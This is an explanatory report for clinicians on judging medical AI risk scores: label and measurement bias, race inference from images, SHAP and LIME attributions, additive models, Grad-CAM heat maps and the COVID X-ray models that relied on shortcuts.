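An ordinary calibration check would have missed it as well. *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, from Chicago Booth, explains that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software was well calibrated for cost in both groups. A calibration check only tests whether predictions agree with the label, so if the label measures the wrong thing, a perfectly calibrated model can still miss the patients who most need help.

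The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness. Chicago Booth reports that the new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. The remedy was to change what the model predicted, and a list of the features behind each score would not have shown the need for that change.

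The bowel cancer model could have a similar fault. Its label is a diagnosis in the records, so anyone with undiagnosed cancer counts as healthy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 10 people with cancer. In the first group, doctors diagnose all 10 within two years. In the second, where fewer people have colonoscopies, they diagnose only 6. The model would estimate the second group's risk as 0.6% instead of 1%. A calibration check against the same records would find no error, because it would also count the 4 undiagnosed people as healthy.

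Sepsis labels have the same weakness. The definition in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study requires a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having it. The choice of definition also affects the results for everyone. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of them. Of the flagged patients, 11.4% had sepsis under the first definition and roughly half that share did under the other two, although the threshold differed slightly between definitions.

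The doctor can ask what the score predicts, and should be wary if the answer is a cost, an admission or a billing code. Patients whose own doctors reviewed them for extra care had some protection, because the doctor could see how ill they were. Only the hospital or manufacturer can test the label properly, by taking patients with the same score and comparing them on another measure of health, such as blood pressure or cancer stage at diagnosis.

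### Measurements that differ between groups

The same feature can mean different things in different patients, even when the label is sound. A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, can read too high in people with darker skin. If a patient's true oxygen level is 88% and the clip shows 92%, a model that uses the reading will underestimate how ill she is. A model trained on such readings may partly correct for the error, but it can also pick up other differences between patients with darker and lighter skin.

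X-rays vary in a similar way, because staff usually X-ray very ill patients at the bedside with a portable machine, which gives a different view of the chest from the standard one. If one group of patients has more bedside X-rays, a threshold that suits the standard view will give that group different error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter, who reduced a gap in missed diagnoses between racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each view. In their own comparison, most of the models still had different false alarm rates by race within the same view, so the view explains only part of the difference.

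Missing measurements can also cause bias. A model that uses the trend in several blood counts has less data on a patient who rarely sees a doctor. If the software treats a missing trend as a normal one, it will underestimate that patient's risk.

The doctor can do more about a problem in the input data than about a faulty label. She can see that an X-ray came from a portable machine or that the last blood count is old, and she can repeat a doubtful measurement or check an oximeter reading with a blood sample. But she cannot tell how much these differences change the model's error rates, so the hospital has to measure that by comparing predictions with outcomes for each patient group and type of equipment.

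### Models that can infer race from an image

Leaving race out of the inputs does not guarantee that a model ignores it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that models could recognise a patient's race from medical images. Radiologists cannot do this, so a doctor cannot tell from the same scan whether race affected the result. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reported that models could learn race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone, such as pulse and blood pressure.

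Researchers have since tried to find out what the image models detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on heart ultrasound videos that predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. The models predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well to other hospitals. The researchers think the models inferred race from other characteristics that tend to differ between racial groups in large sets of patients.

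*RadDiff* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about chest X-rays. The study trained a model to predict race from 15,000 images, then used software to describe in words how the images the model most confidently labelled White differed from those it most confidently labelled Asian. The paper attributes the model's success largely to non-biological differences. This is suggestive, but a difference between two sets of images does not prove that the model used it.

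The ability to infer race also does not prove that a model for detecting disease uses race, or that it treats any group worse. Showing worse treatment requires comparing error rates between groups, as Lotfinia and colleagues did for 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. They found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups for any model at either hospital. But false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays at the first hospital and 6 per 100 at the second.

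Both results can be true at once, as an invented bowel cancer example shows. Suppose everyone in one group, ill or healthy, gets a slightly higher score than similar patients elsewhere. Within the group, the model still ranks people with cancer above people without it just as well, so the AUROC is the same. But more of the group's scores are above the shared threshold. If 100 of 10,000 people in the group have cancer, the model might flag 89 of those 100 and 990 healthy people. About 8 in 100 flagged people in this group would have cancer, compared with 14 in 100 elsewhere.

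The invented group has twice as many needless colonoscopies but fewer missed cancers, so it is not obvious which group is worse off. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same trade-off in the X-ray models, where the group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings.

The pattern persisted when the researchers trained the underlying networks on equal numbers of images from each racial group. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test this remedy, and a hospital that set thresholds by race would have to justify doing so. A correction also may not last. They cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which models that were fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data, so each hospital has to repeat the check.

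The fairness analysis in the 2026 sepsis study by Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the rate of sepsis. The study reported each group's rate of sepsis, typical scores and AUROC, but groups with the same AUROC can differ widely in false alarms. A doctor who wants to know what a flag means for her patient needs the positive predictive value and sensitivity for the patient's group at her hospital's threshold.

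### When there are no figures for the patient's group

Often nobody has published these figures. The doctor then has only an average, which she should not present as a result for people like her patient. The missing figures do not show that the tool is biased.

The hospital can try to measure the model's accuracy for a particular group from its own records, but small groups make the estimate imprecise. If a group includes 20 people with cancer and the model flagged 16 of them, the model's measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Hospitals can pool their results to narrow the range, but not for every possible group, because each patient belongs to many groups at once and there may be only a handful of 62-year-old women with diabetes and the same ethnic background. It makes sense to start with groups where there is reason to expect the model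 to perform differently, such as patients who have fewer tests.

The missing figures matter most for patients with low scores, because they don't get a colonoscopy that could reveal a mistake. Without figures for her patient's group, a doctor has even less reason to let a low score delay a test that the symptoms alone would justify.

### Questions to settle before relying on a result

1. What exactly does the number predict, over what period, and is it a probability or only a score?
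2. Is this patient the kind of person the tool is for, and are the measurements it used complete, recent and reliable?
3. Of every 100 patients flagged at this hospital, at the current threshold, how many have the disease?
4. Of every 100 patients here with a score close to hers, how many have it?
5. What did the developers and testers count as having the disease, and whose illness might their records miss?
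6. What are the positive predictive value and sensitivity in her group, and how many cases are those figures from?
7. What does the doctor know about her that the model does not?

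## Reading the listed reasons behind a risk score

Many risk tools display a short list of "top factors" next to the risk score. For the 62-year-old woman, the screen might list low haemoglobin, weight loss and age, with a bar beside each. Such a list is usually a feature attribution, often calculated using Shapley values. The factors look like causes, so a doctor who does not know how the software produced the list can easily tell the patient something untrue.

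### How the software shares out the risk

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a risk model the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's result and a baseline, here the 1% that the model starts from. The software adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. The change can depend on which features it has already added, so it repeats the process for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average change:

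Shapley value = average over all orders of (output after adding the feature − output before)

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used software package that calculates or approximates these values.

The sums are simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is the risk, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A risk of 1% is −4.6 and a risk of 20% is −1.4, so the woman's list has to account for a rise of 3.2. Suppose that the model uses her haemoglobin, platelets, age and weight loss, which it works out from her weight at past visits:

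1. Low haemoglobin on its own raises the log-odds by 2.1.
2. Weight loss on its own raises them by 0.9.
3. The two together raise them by 2.6, not 3.0, because the model treats them partly as the same evidence.
4. If the software adds haemoglobin first, haemoglobin gets 2.1 and weight loss gets the remaining 0.5.
5. If it adds weight loss first, weight loss gets 0.9 and haemoglobin gets 1.7.
6. The averages are 1.9 for haemoglobin and 0.7 for weight loss.

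In this example, the effects of age and platelets do not depend on the other features, so they are the same in every order.

| Feature | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | +1.9 | 6.7 |
| Weight loss | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Age | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Platelets | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | +3.2 | 24.5 |

Adding 3.2 to −4.6 gives −1.4, or 20%.

These numbers describe changes in the odds, not percentage points. Age doubles the odds wherever it comes in the sum, which takes a risk of 1% to about 2% but a risk of 11% to about 20%. Some tools do show percentage points, so a doctor has to know which scale her screen uses. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%, with age adding 2 points, blood pressure adding 4 and current medication taking away 1.

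Haemoglobin and weight loss overlap by 0.4, and the method takes half of that from each. This equal split is a convention, and nothing about the patient makes it correct, though it seems natural to most people. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a study in which 34 people without special training saw a small model of disease risk based on fever and cough, and divided the credit for a patient who had both. An equal split was the most popular answer.

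### What the bars leave out

The list describes how one model's output for one patient differs from a baseline, but it does not show what would happen if a factor changed. If the woman had not lost weight, the model would have given her about 13%, not the 11% suggested by subtracting weight loss's share of 0.7 from her total. The figures differ because that share is an average over the orders in which features can be added, not the effect of removing weight loss from her record.

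The difference between the model and her body matters much more. A bowel tumour can lower haemoglobin by bleeding. If her doctor prescribed iron tablets and her haemoglobin returned to average, the model's estimate would fall to about 4%, but any tumour would still be there, because the iron would have corrected only an effect of it.

The list also doesn't show whether the prediction is right, because the software calculates the list without using the outcomes of patients with the same score. If somebody had mistyped the patient's haemoglobin as too low, the list would still accurately show that a low value raised the estimate. A doctor can catch such errors by comparing the list with the laboratory report, which is probably the list's best everyday use.

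### Inputs that move together

Ferritin, a protein that stores iron, falls when the body runs short of iron, and haemoglobin often falls too. Suppose the two were low in almost exactly the same patients. One model could use only haemoglobin and give it +1.9, another could use only ferritin and give it +1.9, and a third could use both and give each +0.95. All three would put the woman at 20% and be equally accurate, but her doctor would see different reasons from each.

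The order of the reasons can also change. If a model divided the 1.9 equally among haemoglobin, ferritin and the size of the red blood cells, each would get about 0.6. Weight loss and age, at 0.7, would then come first on the list, even though the signs of iron deficiency together still raised the estimate most.

*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) warns that different models trained on the same data for the same task can have different top features under SHAP, although the models in its example had the same top three. Such differences are most likely when several inputs measure nearly the same thing, as blood tests often do.

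Related inputs also cause a problem in the calculation. To work out the output "before adding haemoglobin", the software has to replace the patient's haemoglobin value, and it commonly takes values from other patients as if the features were independent. It may then score an impossible patient, such as one with a normal haemoglobin and the red-cell volume of someone severely anaemic. *Causal SHAP* (2025) criticises SHAP for this and proposes estimating the causal links between features first.

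Another remedy is to borrow haemoglobin values only from patients who resemble the woman in the features already added. But then ferritin could get credit even if the model doesn't use it, because ferritin helps to predict haemoglobin. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that replacing values independently is correct if the aim is to attribute the model's output to its inputs. Independent replacement is better for a doctor who wants to know what the model did, although the model's output may not mean much for a combination of values that no patient could have.

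An input can be listed as a reason without having any link to the disease. Suppose a model's inputs include whether a patient has recently given blood, which lowers haemoglobin but has nothing to do with bowel cancer. In a donor, low haemoglobin is weaker evidence of cancer, so a good model lowers the estimate, and the list shows blood donation with a negative bar. A reader could conclude that giving blood protects against cancer. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses this pattern and argues that nobody can recognise it from the attributions without knowing what causes what.

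### Compared with whom

A list also depends on its baseline. The same model can produce all three of these lists for the woman, and each ends at 20%:

| Comparison | Starting risk | Haemoglobin | Weight loss | Age | Platelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average person in the records | 1% | +1.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| The same, but aged 62 | 2% | +1.9 | +0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
| The same as the average person, but with her low haemoglobin | 8% | 0 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

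In the last row, age is the top factor and haemoglobin has disappeared because everyone in the comparison group has low haemoglobin. None of the lists is wrong. A clinic that sees only patients with anaemia might find the last one the most useful, since it shows how this patient differs from the others there. But a doctor who tells a patient that her haemoglobin "raised the estimate" must also be able to explain the baseline it was raised from. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the "average" patient in the data may not resemble a typical patient in the clinic.

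### When two methods disagree

LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real record most heavily. The weights in that sum become the listed reasons. Roughly, LIME measures how sensitive the output is to changes near the patient's values, whereas SHAP measures how far those values move the output from a baseline, which LIME does not use.

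SHAP and LIME can give different explanations even when both work correctly. Suppose predicted risk rises steeply as haemoglobin falls from 12 to 10 grams per decilitre, then levels off. For a patient at 8, SHAP would attribute a large share of the predicted risk to haemoglobin. LIME might attribute almost none to it, because a small change from 8 would hardly affect the prediction.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often found that different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of them ignored differences in the size of the numbers and looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

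The researchers turned these concerns into measures. If one method's top three features are haemoglobin, weight loss and age, and another's are age, haemoglobin and platelets, the feature agreement is 67% because the lists share two of three features. The rank agreement is zero because neither shared feature is in the same position on both lists.

They then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods, 86% of responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way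 to decide.

None of those data were medical, but health models show a milder version of the problem. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes a lung cancer survival model for which SHAP and LIME both ranked distant spread of the cancer first but ordered the other features differently. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) found that, on health records, the two methods often shared a top feature but less often agreed on the order. A doctor should therefore put little weight on whether a factor comes third or fifth.

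Clinicians seem to worry less than data scientists do when explanation methods conflict. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The researchers showed the clinicians a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient is deteriorating, along with the top three factors behind the warning according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's factors did.

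The clinicians did not much mind that two methods gave different reasons, as long as the alert was right. Most would have examined the patient and considered the listed factors along with everything else. One senior doctor remarked that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. This is sensible when an alert only sends someone to the bedside, but every alert in the interviews was correct, and a doctor on a ward does not know in advance whether an alert is right. The conflict also matters more if the patient asks for the reasons, because the answer would depend on the method used.

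Some of the clinicians preferred explanations that matched their own thinking. A participant in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular professionals, was also pleased when the blood test they would have guessed appeared at the top of a SHAP list. Such a match is only weak reassurance, because a model that relied on something else related to that blood test could also produce it.

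### How often readers mistake the list for causes

Clinicians can read SHAP bar charts. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) had 30 clinicians each complete eight assessments based on real cases. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values, and in every assessment they reported that the values helped them understand how the algorithm had produced its result.

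A clinician could read every bar in the chart correctly and still believe that raising a patient's haemoglobin would lower her risk of cancer. Few studies appear to have measured how often clinicians make this mistake. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies and noted that such research mostly measures understanding, trust and performance.

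Clinicians' approval of an explanation does not show that they understand it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that removes one feature at a time and reports the change. In two studies, participants felt they understood the simpler explanations better and trusted them more, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference in actual understanding. Much of the preference may have come from reading text instead of a chart.

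Researchers have made the causal mistake in published papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three misreadings from such papers: treating a feature as having caused the prediction, treating its share as the change that would follow from increasing the feature by one unit, and treating its rank in the model as its importance in the disease. No standard attribution method supports any of these without strong extra assumptions.

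In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed explanations of heart disease predictions. They read, for example, that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease the risk by 15%. This statement describes how the model's output changes when someone edits the cholesterol value in the record, but its wording would lead almost anyone to read it as the benefit of treatment. A doctor needs evidence from trials of the treatment to claim that benefit.

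### A model with readable curves

An additive model is an inherently interpretable alternative. It has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the patient's position on each one:

log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(haemoglobin) + f₃(platelets) + …

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lets the curves bend and adds a limited number of terms for pairs of features. The paper's model for predicting death from pneumonia uses 46 features and 10 pairs. Its age curve is flat at about −0.25 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The model uses this curve in its calculation, so a doctor can read an 86-year-old's +0.35 from the graph without a second program to estimate it.

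For the woman with the 20% risk, a model of this type might show +2.1 for haemoglobin, +0.9 for weight loss and −0.4 for having both. Shapley values hide the last term by subtracting 0.2 from each of the other two. If the screen showed that term separately, the doctor could see that the two findings count partly as the same evidence in the model.

Related inputs can share credit for a risk score even when the model's curves are readable. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of the risk that a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and it gave one patient a risk of 93%. The four largest terms were the patient's number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 months and in the last 3 months. A stay in the last 3 months counts in all four. The researchers warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change other curves, and that reading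 the curves as causes is wrong, though tempting.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

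Another team on the project was testing a system that writes its predictions as rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern arose because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, usually sending them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk.

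The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could change. The readable rules exposed the problem, although Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the case as a discovery about a black-box model.

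Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on data from 14,199 patients in the same project, and it was slightly more accurate than the opaque models they compared it with. The asthma pattern reappeared as a single step down in risk on the graph, since asthma is a yes-or-no feature. The graph also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it.

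The graph exposed the error because the model represents asthma's contribution in one place, so anyone who looks through the graphs will find it without first suspecting asthma. In a neural network, the same effect is spread across many weights. A SHAP list might have revealed the error as a negative bar for asthma, but only if somebody had looked at patients with asthma and the method had not attributed the effect to a related feature, such as wheezing.

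Still, nothing in the graph marks the downward step for asthma as a mistake. To recognise it as one, a reader has to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and how hospitals treat such patients. A reader also relies on medical knowledge to accept the upward step for cancer. If that knowledge doesn't explain a change in risk, the graph won't show the cause. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67, which could reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and again at about 86, which could be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that early treatment explains the results for chest pain and lung disease.

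Understanding a listed reason can also require knowing how staff keep records. The heart-rate graph looked strange because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had apparently treated any rate from 40 to 120 as normal and entered it as 0.

An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing the step so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it is easy to justify, but the size of the redrawn step is a matter of opinion because the records contain few patients with asthma who had ordinary treatment. As London argues, whether the term needs repair at all depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original model correct for a health insurer but not for a doctor deciding on treatment.

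### What a doctor can truthfully conclude from the list

The sentences marked "yes" assume that the hospital has tested whether the list is faithful to the model.

| Sentence about the woman with the 20% risk | Truthful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Low haemoglobin raised the program's estimate more than anything else on the list, compared with an average person." | Yes | It describes the model and states the baseline |
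| "The program used a low haemoglobin value, so I have checked it against the laboratory report." | Yes | The list shows which inputs deserve checking |
| "Low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding in the bowel, so it is worth looking into." | Yes | This is a clinical reason, true with or without the list |
| "Your low haemoglobin is causing your risk of cancer." | No | The model learned an association, and the cancer may be causing the low haemoglobin |
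| "If we raise your haemoglobin, your risk will fall." | No | The estimate would fall, but a tumour would remain |
| "Haemoglobin accounts for 60% of your risk." | No | 1.9 is about 60% of 3.2, but that is a share of the change in log-odds |
| "Ferritin isn't on the list, so your iron stores don't matter." | No | The model may have used haemoglobin in its place |
| "These reasons make sense, so the 20% must be right." | No | Only a comparison with what happened to similar patients can show that |

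## Reading a heat map on a medical image

A list of influential pixels would mean nothing to a doctor, so developers usually explain an image model's result with a heat map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of the studies.

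### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Suppose the 62-year-old woman has her colonoscopy, and software that reads the camera's pictures estimates a 70% chance that a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, is cancerous. The software is a convolutional network. Its last image layer is a coarse grid, often seven squares by seven, with hundreds of numbers for each square. Each number in a square comes from a different channel, a filter that responds to some pattern the network learned in training, and is high if that pattern is strong there.

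Grad-CAM turns this layer into a picture, as *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced it, describes:

1. The software runs the picture through the network and keeps each channel's grid of numbers.
2. It calculates how much the cancer score would change if a channel's numbers rose slightly. The average over the grid is that channel's weight.
3. In each square, it multiplies every channel's number by the channel's weight and adds up the results.
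4. It replaces negative sums with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

If a₁, a₂ and so on are the channels' numbers in a square and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, then:

heat = max(0, w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …)

This invented example has three channels. The picture happens to include forceps, a steel instrument for taking tissue samples.

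| Square | Channel 1 (weight 0.5) | Channel 2 (weight 0.2) | Channel 3 (weight −0.3) | Sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Forceps | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Healthy fold | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 | 0 |

The polyp is red on the map but, as with the lung nodule, the map does not show why. The polyp's heat would also be 2.2 if channel 1 had been 0 and channel 2 had been 11. Seeing the separate channels would not help the doctor much, because nobody has given them medical names. A doctor who sees an irregular border in the red patch can easily assume that the network responded to the border too.

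The map also leaves out evidence against cancer. The healthy fold lowered the score, but after step 4 it looks the same as an area that made no difference. The map is only seven squares across, so if the picture is 224 pixels wide, each square is 32 pixels wide. The smooth outline of the red patch comes from enlarging the map. A small polyp might fit inside one square, so the map could not show whether its edge or its centre mattered. Software also commonly scales the colours to the highest value in each picture, so a picture with a low cancer score can still have a bright red patch.

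In many networks, the final step averages each channel over the grid, weights the averages and adds them up to get the score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map in these networks is an exact rearrangement of the score. Before step 4, the sums in all the squares add up to the score, apart from a constant. A doctor who treats the map as further evidence of cancer therefore counts the same evidence twice.

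### Whether the map depends on what the model learned

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, researchers replace the trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and see whether the map changes, as it should. In the second, they train a network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original network.

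According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM, described above, with guided backpropagation, so this result does not apply to plain Grad-CAM. Such a map can still look convincing, for instance if it traces the outlines of what is in the image.

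*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the first test depends on the pictures and the task. When the researchers used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. A hospital buying a product should therefore ask for test results from the same kind of scan and network that the product uses.

Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. Randomising the final step of either network left almost no correlation between the new maps and the old ones, so both passed, but the same maps did poorly in the tests described below.

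### Hiding the highlighted area

A more direct test of faithfulness is to cover the highlighted area and see whether the score falls, as the review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* recommends. Suppose covering the woman's polyp reduces the cancer score from 70% to 20%, while covering a healthy area of the same size reduces it only to 69%. This would confirm that the polyp affected the score, as the map indicated.

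Covering part of an image with a grey square produces a picture unlike any in the training data, so the score may change because of the square itself. Blurring the area instead, or covering more of it, can give a different result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested heat maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans and found that the ranking of the methods depended strongly on how the test was done. A supplier's claim that its maps are faithful therefore means little unless the supplier also describes the test.

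In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied the covering test to language models that can also read chest X-rays. Heat maps for these models often show attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid, usually of 256 patches, covered the patches one at a time, and recorded how much covering each one changed the model's answer. A faithful map would be brightest over the patches that mattered most.

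The correlation between brightness and effect was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, for three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and for the general model Qwen3-VL. On a second set of X-rays, it was about +0.06 for the MedGemma versions. All these values are close to zero, so the maps are better described as uninformative than as reversed. A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it hardly used the X-ray and gave the same answer without it 99.1% of the time.

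The researchers also tested Grad-CAM on two ordinary X-ray classifiers. The maps for both highlighted the disease significantly more often than chance would, which suggests that the measurement method was sound. But the researchers report the correlation only for the language models, and on some measures of placement a MedGemma map did better than one of the classifiers. The study is good evidence against attention maps in these language models, but weaker evidence that Grad-CAM maps are faithful.

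### Comparing the map with a radiologist

Researchers can also check whether the map highlights the disease. This doesn't test whether the map is faithful to what the model used. A faithful map for the pneumonia model that relied on hospital marks would score badly because it would highlight those marks instead of the disease.

In 2022, Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the study, in which all seven methods located disease less well than the radiologists. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes the team's view that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

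The gap remains in more recent work. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 findings on Stanford X-rays that radiologists had also located, and counted how often the brightest point of the heat map was inside the outlined disease. It was inside for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the points radiologists marked as most representative.

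How often the heat map's brightest point fell in the right place depended heavily on the condition. At the hospital where the convolutional network was trained, the brightest point was on the heart, a large target, in 96.4% of cases of an enlarged heart. For thickening of the lining around the lungs, in X-rays from Vietnam, it was in the right place in 5.3% of cases. A single average for a product's heat maps could therefore hide conditions for which they almost always highlight the wrong place.

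### Whether a convincing map makes the result more likely to be right

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map that highlights the wrong area could warn a doctor that the result is wrong. They used 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. They had trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so the test included many errors to detect.

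To measure how concentrated the heat was on the chest, the researchers divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the picture's area. If the chest covers half the picture and has 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the whole picture would give 1.

For the convolutional network, the typical value was about 1.6 whether the flag was right or wrong, and fewer than 3% of flags had a value below 1. A wrong result therefore usually came with a map that looked reasonable. At the training hospital, the measure separated right flags from wrong ones no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48. The network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold, did better, with an AUROC of 0.65.

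In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half in which the network was more confident reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by their maps slightly raised the false share. Because the relationship between map concentration and false flags differed between hospitals, a rule about maps learned at one could mislead doctors at another. Combining the maps with the network's confidence, using a formula set at the training hospital, never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01.

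The researchers measured only whether the heat was on the chest, while a radiologist would check whether it was on the disease. An expert might therefore still notice some errors from a map. But their finding shows that heat in a medically sensible place is poor grounds for telling a patient that the model's result is right.

### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Heat maps have been more useful for finding faults in a model as a whole. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published models that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the models relied on shortcuts.

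When a disease was new, researchers often took all their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and all the others from another. A model could then get nearly every answer right by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. Hospitals differ, for example, in the letters they place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and in how they position patients.

DeGrave and colleagues could not get the original trained models, so they built their own from the published descriptions. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they made hundreds, with small variations. The models did well on X-rays held back from the original data, but their accuracy was "reduced by half" on X-rays from elsewhere, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington. The researchers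 had expected a second collection, from a single region, to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it also did worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

The heat maps helped to explain why accuracy fell. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the side markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. To test these clues, the researchers trained another network to alter X-rays of uninfected patients until they resembled those of infected ones, and the reverse. The original models usually misclassified the altered images, so the alterations must have included features the models used. The researchers also swapped the text markers between pairs of X-rays, which changed the models' results.

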